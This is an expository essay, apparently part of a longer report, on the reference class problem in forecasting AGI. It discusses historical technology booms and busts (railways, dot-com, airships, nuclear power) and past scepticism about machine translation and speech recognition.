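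Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects the theory that defines probability as the frequency of an outcome within a class, and also versions of its rivals, including some that treat probability as a degree of belief. People sometimes treat it as a defect of the frequency theory alone. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that purely statistical tools can make the problem much smaller when statisticians make many predictions at once, for instance about every applicant for a loan, but cannot solve it for an individual case. The arrival of AGI is an individual case, so these tools would not solve the problem there.

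### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked the members how long a finished draft would take, and they guessed between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert, whose own guess had been in line with the others, said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but nobody ever used the book.

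Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's estimate an inside view because it came from the details of the project. The expert's figures gave an outside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Experiments support this for everyday tasks. In a 1995 experiment summarised in the LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view*, students who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Students who only said when they would finish expected to be done four days before. Both groups finished three days before. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association, which in 2005 encouraged planners to use the outside view alongside their traditional methods.

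Kahneman is more careful about the textbook story than many people who retell it. He calls the accuracy of the expert's figures a fluke, and says the outside view gives a rough idea of the answer "if the reference class is properly chosen". He treats this estimate only as a starting point, which the forecaster should adjust for what is known about the particular case.

The economist Robin Hanson was applying the idea to future technology by 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a futurist mailing list, he asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of checking how long similar ones took. The phrase "outside view" later became popular among people who discuss AGI, who used it more broadly. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, lists things he had heard people call an outside view, including extending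 a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, and reacting to how strange a claim sounds. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, and objects that the other methods get undeserved credit from the experiments on reference classes.

His 20% is an impression from memory, and some readers still find the phrase useful for reasoning from patterns rather than from mechanisms. But the complaint applies to much scepticism about AGI. Someone who says that history makes them doubtful may have counted past cases, may have lowered an estimate because enthusiasts' predictions tend to be too early, or may just feel that AGI sounds like science fiction. Any of these may be reasonable, but the Christmas-shopping experiment supports only counting past cases.

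### Classes people could use for AGI

The table lists eight candidates. The percentages are chances of AGI between the start of 2021 and the end of 2036, calculated with Davidson's formula.

| Past cases | What they suggest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dated predictions of AGI | Present dates will pass without it | No success is possible until AGI exists |
| Ambitious goals that a scientific field is openly pursuing | 4% to 12% | Davidson's examples are all successes |
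| Developments that transformed work and society | Less than 8% | At most a couple of cases |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 6% | Proving a theorem is not much like building a machine |
| Particular AI tasks once called out of reach | Confident doubts about machines can be wrong | The tasks were narrow, and people remember the doubts that failed |
| Technologies that fell out of favour | A slump does not rule out later success | People forget the ones that never recovered |
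| Recent forecasts of AI progress | How far, and in which direction, present forecasters tend to err | Short periods and narrow measures |
| Predictions of catastrophe | Most alarms are false | Nobody could have recorded an extinction |

The three rows about scientific goals, transformative developments and conjectures come from Davidson, who used them to estimate how likely the first year of AI research was to produce AGI. For example, if a quarter of comparable problems are solved within twenty years of effort, a figure he made up for illustration, the matching first-year chance is 1/61. For ambitious scientific goals, he listed 11 achievements and found that the median took 75 years. Counting from 1956, that gives 2031, but the list could include only goals that people eventually reached, so it makes AGI by then look more likely than it should. He tried to allow for this with a cautious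 estimate of 1/300, against an optimistic one of 1/50.

Davidson considers ambitious scientific goals his most informative class and conjectures his least, although he has the best data on conjectures. He used a fourth class, the technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020, to set an upper limit, because a method that predicted many world-changing inventions every decade would be suspect. His range of 1/1000 to 1/100 draws on all four classes. His reviewers suggested other comparisons, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and cheap gold from lead. Someone who thought those were better comparisons would arrive at a much lower number.

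People disagree even more about what to compare with the claim that AI will improve itself and quickly transform the world. A LessWrong user called taw, in *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, put this claim among beliefs in the coming of a new world, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Hanson compared it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of faster growth. From these he extrapolated a future economy that doubles every week or two, which shows that an outside view need not be cautious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reports both answers in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, would choose the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design, and would conclude that people who expect things to go on much as before will look foolish. He calls such exchanges "reference class tennis".

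### Every first achievement follows a run of failures

Just before the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, everyone who had predicted a powered aeroplane by an earlier date had been wrong, and so had everyone who had predicted a perpetual motion machine. Someone who knew only this could not have told which of the two machines was about to work.

Until someone does a thing for the first time, every expired prediction of it must have failed, whether success is a week away or impossible. An unbroken run of failed predictions is therefore equally probable in both situations, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The 0% success rate for dated predictions of AGI shows only that AGI does not exist yet. The decades of effort without success are evidence, but Davidson's calculation already includes them.

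Success would not improve the record much, either. If AGI arrived in 2028, Herbert Simon would still have been wrong about 1980 and I. J. Good about 1994. Even when people eventually reach a goal, most of the dated predictions about it may be wrong, because forecasters can predict dates that are too early for decades before it happens.

People in 1903 had other ways to tell a flying machine from a perpetual motion machine. In the discussion below taw's post, Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers as a counterexample, and another commenter asked whether the same reasoning would make people believe in perpetual motion. A third replied that people think perpetual motion is impossible because of physics, not because nobody has built a working machine. Heavier-than-air flight was plainly possible, because birds do it. Human brains similarly show that general intelligence is possible, so AGI resembles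 flight more than perpetual motion in this respect. But birds had been flying throughout the centuries in which inventors failed, so their example didn't show when people would succeed.

The commenter who raised perpetual motion also made a better argument. He said he would not have believed in the Wrights' aeroplane until they demonstrated it, because cranks greatly outnumber successful inventors and an outsider can't distinguish a sound technical argument from a plausible bad one. That is a sensible policy for an outsider, but it relies on a different class of cases, people who make extraordinary claims, and some of them turn out to be right. Under this policy, an outsider should still look at demonstrations, so it is no reason to ignore what present AI systems can do.

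### Rules for choosing

Most people who have thought about the problem recommend choosing past cases that succeeded or failed for reasons that could also apply to the new one. Muehlhauser, in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), says an outside view works best when the causes are similar. Yudkowsky adds that the new case should differ from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. A student's next essay meets this test, so if the student finished the last three a day or two before the deadline, they will probably finish the next one then too, whatever they plan. AGI fails the test for every class in the table, so those comparisons are analogies and deserve less confidence than a prediction based on the student's record.

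The rule is still useful for comparing one analogy with another. Simon may have been wrong because he thought that playing chess contained the core of human thought, in which case his failure is weak evidence about forecasters who don't believe that. Or he may have been wrong because researchers who see a machine do one impressive thing tend to expect it to do everything else soon, which would make his failure relevant today. Deciding between these explanations requires a view about how AI research works, and the outside view was supposed to avoid the need for one. Manheim accepts this, and says that every reference class depends on a model of the world. In forecasting contests he predicted share prices from the options market, a method that depends on a theory about markets, and did far better than rivals who used past price movements.

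People can also use a theory of causes to predict that a long trend is about to end. The speed of a single computer processor doubled regularly for decades, through several changes of design, until about 2004. Muehlhauser presents the end of this trend as a successful prediction by people who understood the physics of heat and energy use. A researcher working for him later checked the semiconductor industry's own reports and found a more mixed record. The reports described, well in advance, the problems that would stop the trend and roughly when these would become serious, but their speed targets remained far too high until 2007.

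Another rule is to gather the cases before finding out how they ended. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complains that believers in long-range forecasting list predictions that look prescient, while skeptics list failures. A fairer method would be to check every forecast in a set of old documents. He commissioned a study along these lines and found it hard to learn from. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, so even when a forecast was clearly wrong, it was hard to judge how bad the mistake was. The rule removes one bias, but may leave few cases that anyone can score.

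It would also help to choose the reference class before seeing what answer it gives. taw did the reverse by inviting readers to find a class in which superhuman AI is highly probable, which requires them to search by the answer. Davidson doesn't fully follow this rule either. He chose his four classes partly because he could get numbers from them, and he checked his inputs against his sense of a reasonable result. Nobody who follows the subject can fully follow the rule now, because they already know the usual classes and the answers they give. They can instead test a class by applying it to another question. A critic who dismisses AGI because every prediction that gave a date for it has failed should be willing to dismiss a first working fusion power plant, or a first crewed landing on Mars, on the same grounds.

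The remaining rule is to use several classes and weight them by relevance, as Davidson does. Muehlhauser also recommends this, and suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" as a reminder that there are others. Weighting keeps a forecaster from relying entirely on one bad comparison, but choosing the weights takes judgment. Someone who gives equal weight to mathematical conjectures (6%) and dated predictions of AGI (0%) gets 3%, half the estimate from conjectures alone, because they included a class that could not have contained a success. It is better to leave such a class out than to give it a small weight for the sake of balance.

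### Whether "no class fits" is an excuse

Sceptics reply that people who find fault with every reference class usually want to escape a base rate they dislike. Hanson, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, warns that people usually defend an inside view by explaining why their case is exceptional, and recalls the investors who thought the old rules did not apply to internet companies. He advises keeping "a wary open mind". The research on planning supports him, since the students who finished later than they expected could presumably have explained why this time would be different. Hanson also argues that new theories are easy to invent, so people should prefer ideas that have already proved useful on familiar problems, especially when thinking about the distant future.

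The warning is good, but it applies to both sides, since a sceptic can avoid an unwelcome base rate by choosing the one reference class certain to give a rate of zero. The people in the experiments also had long records of doing the same sort of task, whereas nobody has built AGI. Yudkowsky objects mainly to using the outside view to end an argument, as though finding a base rate made the details of the case irrelevant. Hanson denied having done that and pointed out that he had debated the details at length.

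Hanson's suspicion is most justified when someone rejects every comparison and then announces a confident date. Legg's provisional 65% is far above any percentage in the table, so most of it has to come from evidence about present systems and how fast they are improving. Critics are entitled to ask for that evidence and examine it closely. If it is poor, they should return to something like Davidson's few per cent rather than zero.

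## Technologies that crashed after a boom and later succeeded, and those that did not

AI research went through two slumps before the present boom. Critics take each slump as a sign that the claims before it were empty, and expect this boom to end the same way. Enthusiasts reply that important technologies usually disappoint for a while before they succeed. If that is true, a crash in AI investment would be no reason to doubt the technology.

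### Theories in which a bust is a normal stage

The best-known version of the enthusiasts' reply is the "hype cycle", a chart that Jackie Fenn drew in 1995 for Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology. It divides the life of a technology into five phases. In the "innovation trigger", a possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product. At the "peak of inflated expectations", a few success stories appear alongside many failures. In the "trough of disillusionment", trials disappoint, interest wanes and some producers go out of business. On the "slope of enlightenment", people learn what the technology is good for, and on the "plateau of productivity" it goes mainstream. Every year Gartner places a selection of technologies on this curve. Gartner (2024) chose 25 and put generative AI just past the peak.

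Any technology that attracts publicity can reach the peak of Gartner's hype cycle, but the slope after the trough describes only the technologies that survive. Gartner's more recent guidance allows for some technologies becoming "obsolete before plateau". However, the line on the chart always goes back up, so a technology in the trough looks as though it is about to recover.

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez describes five revolutions since the 1770s, built around mechanised industry, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and the car, and computing. In her account, investors in each one see early profits and pour money into the new industries until prices no longer reflect what the companies can earn. During this frenzy, they finance canals, tracks or cables on a scale that cautious investors never would. Many lose their money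 in the crash that follows, but the infrastructure remains. Governments then bring finance under control, and businesses use the cheap infrastructure in a long period of broader growth.

Perez's theory is about whole economies, so it doesn't imply that any particular technology will recover. She also chose the revolutions she studied because they had transformed the economy. The theory may be a good guide to what happens after a crash if AI turns out to be a revolution of that kind, but we can't use it to determine whether AI is one.

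### British railways in the 1840s

Trains had run between Liverpool and Manchester since 1830, so by the 1840s railways were known to work, and investors wanted many more of them. Parliament, which had to approve each line, authorised 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko calculates in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) that private investors spent more than twice as much on building railways in 1847 as Britain spent on its armed forces.

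An index of railway shares stood at 167.9 in the summer of 1845 and had lost 64% of its value by the end of 1849. Many people blamed fraud, which was common, but Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, puts most of the blame on bad forecasts. Promoters had promised that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and bring in £2,000 a mile each year, or 10% of the building cost, before running expenses. The lines cost 50% to 100% more than promised, and most seem to have brought in only £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year, or 2.5% to 5% of what they cost to build.

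Meanwhile the railways kept growing, from 2,536 miles in service in 1845 to 6,890 in 1851. Companies had spent so much on unfinished lines that completing them for a small return seemed better than getting nothing. In 1855 *The Economist* judged that the railways were mechanically "an honour to our age and country" but "commercially, they are great failures". The commercial failure was only partial. The main lines were still paying dividends in the early 1850s, though smaller ones, after new investment had largely stopped. This contradicted the pamphleteer Arthur Smith, who had claimed in 1848 that railways made no profit and paid dividends out of new investors' money.

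Railway share prices collapsed and the business disappointed, but the technology did what engineers said it would. Britain as a whole probably gained, since it got a national railway network largely at the expense of its middle and upper classes. Railway shares recovered from their low at the end of 1849 and did not fall that far again that century, but Odlyzko notes that contemporaries never thought the recovery had properly rewarded the investors.

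The railway boom of the mid-1830s was about half the size of the one in the 1840s and just as speculative. Share prices fell when it ended, but the lines made money once they opened. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) counts it as a wild speculation that paid off, and he traces the disaster of the 1840s to this success. Because investors had seen sceptics proved wrong once, they ignored good evidence that there would not be enough traffic for thousands more miles of railway. People who expect AI to recover from any bust because other technologies did could make the same mistake.

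### The internet after 2000

The Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, rose from 1,005 in August 1995 to 5,132 in March 2000. By September 2002 it had fallen to 1,185, a loss of nearly 77%, or $4.4 trillion. Goldfarb and Kirsch calculate in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) that, adjusted for inflation, the index did not regain its peak until January 2018.

Their main example is the online toy shop eToys. In February 2000 the stock market valued it at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, although it had sold only $30 million of toys in 1999, about as much as Toys "R" Us could sell in a day. Its chief executive, Toby Lenk, said the company was losing money on purpose to build its brand. It closed in March 2001. Lenk was right that people would come to buy toys on the internet, and Toys "R" Us went bankrupt in 2017, but other companies made the money from online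 toy sales.

Telephone companies made a similar mistake with infrastructure. Executives said that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year, and American companies spent around $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic cable that they did not yet need. Several of the cable's owners went bankrupt, but the cable remained, and later internet companies could use it cheaply. This is the sort of case Perez has in mind. The number of internet users grew from about 400 million in 2000 to more than five billion by the mid-2020s.

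Internet use grew throughout the dot-com crash. Share prices fell because investors had misjudged which companies would profit and how soon, not because the technology had failed. In the first AI winter, funding fell largely because programs could not do what the researchers had promised. The internet is therefore a poor parallel, and its crash is weak evidence that AI's past slumps were normal.

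### Passenger airships

In the late 1920s many people expected airships to carry passengers across the oceans. The *Graf Zeppelin*, a German airship, flew round the world in 1929, and the builders of the Empire State Building announced that its mast would moor transatlantic airships. In 1936 the *Hindenburg* crossed the Atlantic in two or three days, while the fastest liners took at least four.

But airships kept crashing. Britain gave up its programme after the R101 burned in 1930, killing 48 people. Storms destroyed one large American naval airship in 1933 and another in 1935. When the *Hindenburg* caught fire in New Jersey in May 1937, 36 people died. The Germans had filled it with flammable hydrogen because the United States controlled almost all the world's helium and would not export it. In 1939 Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic by flying boat, and aeroplanes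 soon became far faster than any airship could be.

Airships failed as a technology. They could fly, and the *Graf Zeppelin* covered more than a million miles without injuring a passenger, but engineers never made them safe in bad weather or fast enough to compete. Governments paid for much of the work, so there was no great boom in airship shares to collapse. The internet had a financial bust even though the technology worked, so financial and technical failure can occur separately.

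### Nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Historians disagree about whether he meant ordinary nuclear reactors or nuclear fusion, which no power plant used. The commission made a clearer forecast in the early 1970s, when it expected about 1,000 reactors to be supplying the United States by 2000, but the actual number was 104.

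Nuclear reactors worked, and France came to get most of its electricity from them, but the American nuclear business failed because of cost. The Congressional Budget Office reported in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) that 75 American plants begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their original estimates. Utilities cancelled more than a hundred others. Worldwide, nuclear power's share of electricity peaked in the 1990s at about 17% and has since fallen to about 9%.

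Whether nuclear power counts as a failure depends on which promise it is judged against. Strauss's promise about price was completely wrong and the commission's forecast was off by a factor of ten, but a physicist who had said in 1940 that splitting atoms could light cities would have been right. AI could prove similarly ambiguous. Machines that could do any intellectual task but cost more than the people they would replace would meet the usual definition of AGI but not Davidson's, which includes a limit on cost.

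### How often technologies recover

Four well-known cases can't show how often recovery happens. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, looked for a review of Gartner's old hype cycle charts, found none, and wrote his own, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). He concluded that the typical technology does not follow the curve. Some entries on the 1995 chart, such as object-oriented programming, became so common that people rarely discuss them, while others, such as "emergent computing", vanished. Speech recognition looked almost ready in 1995 but took decades more. Smartphones first appeared in 2006, already on the "slope of enlightenment", the recovery stage, without having been at the peak.

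*The Economist* extended this work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. Many others become widely used without a slump. It also estimated that six in ten of the technologies that slump never recover.

These are the most useful figures available, but the data behind them are poor:

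- Gartner's analysts decide which technologies to include, and judge by eye where to place them.
- A technology can disappear from the chart because it succeeded, because it failed or because Gartner renamed it.
- The charts go back only to 1995, so a technology that takes forty years to recover counts as a failure.
- The entries differ hugely in size, from a single programming method to the whole of generative AI.

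Academic studies have reached different conclusions. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's own databases and found that the data did not fit it consistently. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which followed the general pattern. That result is surprising given *The Economist*'s figure of one in five. Part of the explanation may be that Gartner places every technology on its chart somewhere along the same curve, so a researcher who uses those placements will tend to find the pattern whether or not it is real.

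Newer work has mostly tried to explain the cycle. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference paper, calls the evidence for it "mixed" and presents a computer simulation in which media attention pushes expectations ahead of performance. The simulated technology booms, disappoints and then recovers. But it recovers because its performance keeps improving, and people don't know whether a real technology in a slump will keep improving. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026), in *Mirage of maturity*, argue that social dynamics alone can produce the whole pattern. If so, even a revival of enthusiasm would be weak evidence that a technology had matured.

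### What a bust is evidence of

*The Economist*'s figures imply that about four in ten technologies recover from a slump, so a slump is neither a normal stage on the way to success nor proof of failure. To judge whether a slump should raise or lower confidence in a technology, we also need the success rate of technologies that never slumped.

*The Economist*'s two published estimates allow a rough calculation. If 20 out of 100 technologies slump and then succeed, and these are 40% of those that slump, then 50 slump altogether and 30 of them fail. The other 50 never slump. We can't tell from the estimates how many of those succeed, so the table shows three possibilities. The last column is the chance of a slump among technologies that succeed divided by the chance among those that fail.

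| Successes among the 50 that never slump | Success rate of all 100 | Success rate after a slump | Likelihood ratio of a slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| 35 | 55% | 40% | 0.5 |

If only 10 of the others succeed, a slump is slight evidence that a technology will succeed, perhaps because technologies that never excite anyone rarely catch on. If 35 do, it is slight evidence that the technology will fail. *The Economist*'s remark that many technologies spread without a slump is some support for the last row, but "many" could mean almost any number. The evidence is weak in all three rows. Someone who gave a technology an even chance of success would, after a slump, change that to about 61% in the top row and 35% in the bottom one.

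Recovery seems more common than it is because people remember the technologies that recovered. People know that the internet survived the dot-com crash because they use it every day. Few could name a technology that reached the peak of Gartner's hype cycle in 1998 and then disappeared, so such technologies seldom come up in arguments about AI. The revival of neural networks after two periods of neglect has the same weakness as an example, since people cite it because it happened.

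Goldfarb and Kirsch compared cases more carefully. They point out that studying only famous bubbles is like studying the diet of champion racehorses without checking what the losers ate. So they examined 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, including some that never set off a speculative boom. They identify four things that make a bubble more likely: uncertainty about how anyone will profit, companies whose fortunes depend on that one technology, a persuasive story about the future, and inexperienced investors who can buy the shares.

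A financial bust is poor evidence about whether a technology works, because it depends a good deal on who could invest and what they believed about profits. The telephone was as important an invention as the radio, but ordinary people could hardly buy telephone shares before 1881. In 1879 a few hundred people owned all of the National Bell company. Its shares rose from $50 to $600 within months, and Goldfarb and Kirsch can't tell whether that was a bubble or a sensible response to a legal settlement with its main rival. By contrast, anyone could buy shares in the Radio Corporation of America. They rose from $43 in 1926 to $568 in 1929 and fell to $15 in 1932, though radio was a success throughout.

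### The present investment boom

People often mix arguments about AI share prices with arguments about AGI. In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, compared the AI boom with the dot-com years in *Beyond the AI hype*. It reported that investors valued OpenAI at about 46 times its annual revenue, against 12 times for software companies generally. CFG still considered the boom more solid than the dot-com bubble, because the largest AI companies already had substantial sales and more customers than they could serve. It also cited an OpenAI employee's estimate that the price of using AI models had fallen by 99% in eighteen months.

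That last figure is better evidence that the technology will succeed than that its investors will profit. Falling prices help everyone who uses AI, but they hurt a company that has borrowed to build a data centre and must charge less for its output each year, unless it sells enough more to make up the difference. Similarly, cheap fibre-optic capacity after 2000 was good for internet users but ruinous for the companies that had laid the cables.

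Investors could lose a great deal of money on AI even if researchers achieve what they predicted. Suppose Shane Legg is right and minimal AGI exists before 2028. If several companies can build it, competition may push its price close to its running cost, and perhaps none of them will earn enough to justify what they spent. AI companies could also make excellent profits for decades without producing AGI, by selling programs that write software and answer customers' questions, much as the expert system R1 paid off in the 1980s.

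Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* describes a study by Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez that used public data to test Gartner's forecast that generative AI was entering the "trough of disillusionment". They found that its popularity was still growing. This counts against the forecast, but growing use doesn't rule out a crash, since internet use also grew while the Nasdaq lost three quarters of its value.

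A bust would matter more to forecasts of when AGI will arrive than to judgments about whether it is possible. Progress in AI now depends on very expensive computing, so if investors stopped paying for it, researchers would have to train smaller systems or wait longer for large ones. A crash in 2027 would be a good reason to lower the estimated chance of AGI by 2030, even for someone who thought the technology sound, but a much weaker reason to lower the chance by 2060.

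Perez's account is less reassuring about AI than about railways or fibre, because AI chips become outdated within several years, whereas a railway line can last for a century and a fibre-optic cable for decades. If a crash lasted several years, later researchers would inherit buildings, power connections and a large body of published methods, but few computers worth using. The methods may be the most valuable part, but they are also the hardest to compare with anything in Perez's account, because the investors she describes left behind things that other people could use without first improving them.

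## Doubts that proved wrong: machine translation, speech recognition and neural networks

People who argue from past overpromising count the mistakes of enthusiasts. To judge whether sceptics are more reliable, we also need to know how often they were wrong. Between 1966 and 1969, eminent scientists published severe criticism of research on machine translation, speech recognition and neural networks. American funding for all three fell, but all three eventually succeeded.

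A critic of a line of research may think that its present methods don't work, that success is a long way off, or that the goal isn't worth pursuing. People often fail to separate these judgements, but a critic can be right about one and wrong about the others.

### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the organisers had chosen sentences it could handle. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. American defence and intelligence agencies paid for about a decade of research because they wanted to read Soviet science.

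By 1964 the agencies were worried about the lack of progress and wanted an independent review (Hutchins, 2014). The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce, the Bell Labs research director who had disagreed with John McCarthy in 1961. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as producing useful text by computer without a person translating or editing any of it. The committee found that nobody had done this for general scientific writing and that nobody was close to doing so.

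Much of its evidence on cost came from the US Air Force, which was translating about 100,000 Russian words a day by machine and paying people to correct the results. The corrected translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, not counting overheads or the equipment. The Air Force's own translators cost $40 and outside contractors $33. Another government service, which sent work to freelance translators, charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and experts preferred its translations. The service also promised 50 pages in 15 days, while a machine-translated document took 109 days on average, mostly because of queues, editing and production.

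To assess translation quality, ALPAC drew on a 1965 study that compared how well people read the same Russian documents in raw machine translation, human-corrected machine translation and human translation. The table shows how much worse readers did with the machine versions than with the human one.

| | Physics, raw | Physics, corrected | Earth sciences, raw | Earth sciences, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
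| Less accurate by | 10% | 3% | 16% | 5% |
| Slower by | 21% | 11% | 21% | 11% |
| Comprehension lower by | 29% | 13% | 25% | 23% |

ALPAC also printed four programs' translations of passages from an article on space biology. The Russian for "guinea pigs" literally means "little sea pigs", and one program wrote "the maritime piglets" while another wrote "sea SVINKI". The committee set these translations beside some sentences from the 1954 demonstration and remarked that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this comparison perhaps a major flaw, because the 1954 program handled only a restricted set of sentences, while the later ones had to cope with unprepared text. He is right that the comparison doesn't show a decline, but it does show how misleading the demonstration had been, which seems to have been ALPAC's point.

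Hutchins has a better complaint about how ALPAC reported the experiment in which translators corrected machine output. Eight translators found correcting harder than translating, six found it about the same and eight found it easier. But in the main report, ALPAC quoted at length a translator who thought correcting took at least as long as starting from scratch.

The committee thought quick success in machine translation "very unlikely", but did not say it was impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible and economical some day but thought it "anybody's guess" how soon. ALPAC wanted the government to support computational linguistics (the study of language with computers) as a science, and Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year. The committee also recommended practical aids for human translators. At a German military agency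 in Mannheim, translators who had a computer-made list of the technical terms in a text made a third fewer errors than those without one, who took 66% longer. But the committee saw no need for machines to do the translating. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 in an average month.

Machine translation lost most of its American funding, and by Hutchins's account substantial funding did not return for about twenty years. A few projects continued, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Georgetown's project had already lost its funding in 1963, before ALPAC existed. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, thought the ALPAC report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Hutchins recalls that for years afterwards researchers kept quiet about their interest in machine translation.

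Research revived in the 1980s, at first with new designs that still relied on hand-written rules, as Hutchins, in *Machine Translation*, describes. Then a group at IBM tried something different. The Canadian parliament publishes its debates in English and French, so the group had a huge collection of sentences paired with their translations. In a method it published in 1990, the computer takes a French sentence *f* and looks for the English sentence *e* that is most probable given *f*. By Bayes' rule, this is the *e* that makes the following product largest:

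P(*f* | *e*) × P(*e*)

P(*f* | *e*), the translation model, is the probability that someone who meant *e* would put it in French as *f*. The computer estimates it from the paired sentences. P(*e*), the language model, is the probability that anyone would say *e* in English, and estimating it takes only English text. Suppose *f* is "J'ai faim". With invented numbers, the translation model might give 0.02 for the literal "I have hunger" and 0.01 for "I am hungry". If the language model makes "I am hungry" a hundred times as likely as "I have hunger", the product of the two probabilities is fifty times higher for "I am hungry", so the computer chooses it without a hand-written rule about how the French talk about hunger.

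At first, the system gave acceptable translations for only 48% of 73 test sentences, all from a vocabulary of about a thousand words. It got better as researchers refined the models and gave them more text, and by the mid-2000s Google was offering this kind of translation free on the web. In 2016 Google began switching to neural networks that process a whole sentence and then produce the translation word by word. In its own side-by-side tests, this cut errors by an average of 60%. The transformer, the network design behind present language models, comes from a 2017 Google paper whose main experiments were in translation. In 2025 and 2026 people could get quick and usually accurate translations between major languages from a language model that also writes software and answers questions. Translation was still weaker for languages with little written text.

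ALPAC was right about the programs of 1966, and its view that useful machine translation of general text was a long way off held for decades. But it underestimated how much such translation would be worth. The committee measured how much translation the government was already buying and found that existing translators could supply it. It also had evidence of a much larger demand, since readers wanted five times as many translations as one free programme could provide. ALPAC dismissed this evidence because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable", but people now translate so many web pages because it is free to do so.

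Hutchins makes a related criticism, that ALPAC considered only the American government's need for translation from Russian. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, replies that if the technology was no good and overpriced for Americans, it is hard to see whom it would have suited. But it suited Canadian weather forecasters, whose bulletins a program called METEO translated from English into French starting in 1977. Hand-written rules were enough for this because forecasters use so few words.

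### Speech recognition

By 1952, engineers at Bell Labs had built a machine that recognised spoken digits. IBM showed another at the 1964 World's Fair, and in 1967 Science News reported on an IBM device that recognised the words "one" to "nine". Many researchers hoped to go further and build a "phonetic typewriter", which would type whatever anyone said to it.

In 1969 Pierce attacked this work in a letter to an acoustics journal, "Whither Speech Recognition?". Its abstract, which IEEE (2021) reproduces, says in part, "Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous." Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, quotes ruder passages from the letter, in which Pierce says that speech recognition attracted money much as schemes for extracting gold from the sea did, and that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." Pierce compared the researchers to mad inventors and called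 their work "an experience, not an experiment". He said they would build an elaborate system, it would do very little or fail in some obscure way, and nobody would learn anything definite.

Pierce also made a scientific argument that a general phonetic typewriter was impossible unless it had intelligence and a knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's. He noted that on a noisy train, native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't, because they constantly guess what people are likely to say. He knew of systems that got 95% of words right under favourable conditions, but their performance fell drastically outside those conditions, and he couldn't see an economic use for them.

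Bell Labs stopped its research on speech recognition. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a Japanese article with the same title as the letter, says the work resumed only after several years, under a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Pierce's position at Bell Labs may have mattered as much as the letter. Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report, and that most American researchers either left the field or kept to small problems, such as recognising a few isolated words from one speaker. But in 1971 ARPA (later DARPA) began a large programme on understanding speech, and IBM started its own group the following year.

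IBM took up speech recognition because it feared that customers would soon have all the computing power they needed, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use up a lot more, according to Jelinek (2009), *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*. Frederick Jelinek, who came for a summer job and ended up running the group, was an expert on sending messages through noisy channels, and he treated speech as one of these messages. The speaker has a string of words in mind, and the computer receives only the sound and has to find the words that most probably produced it. IBM later used the same formula for translation, with a translation model in place of the acoustic model.

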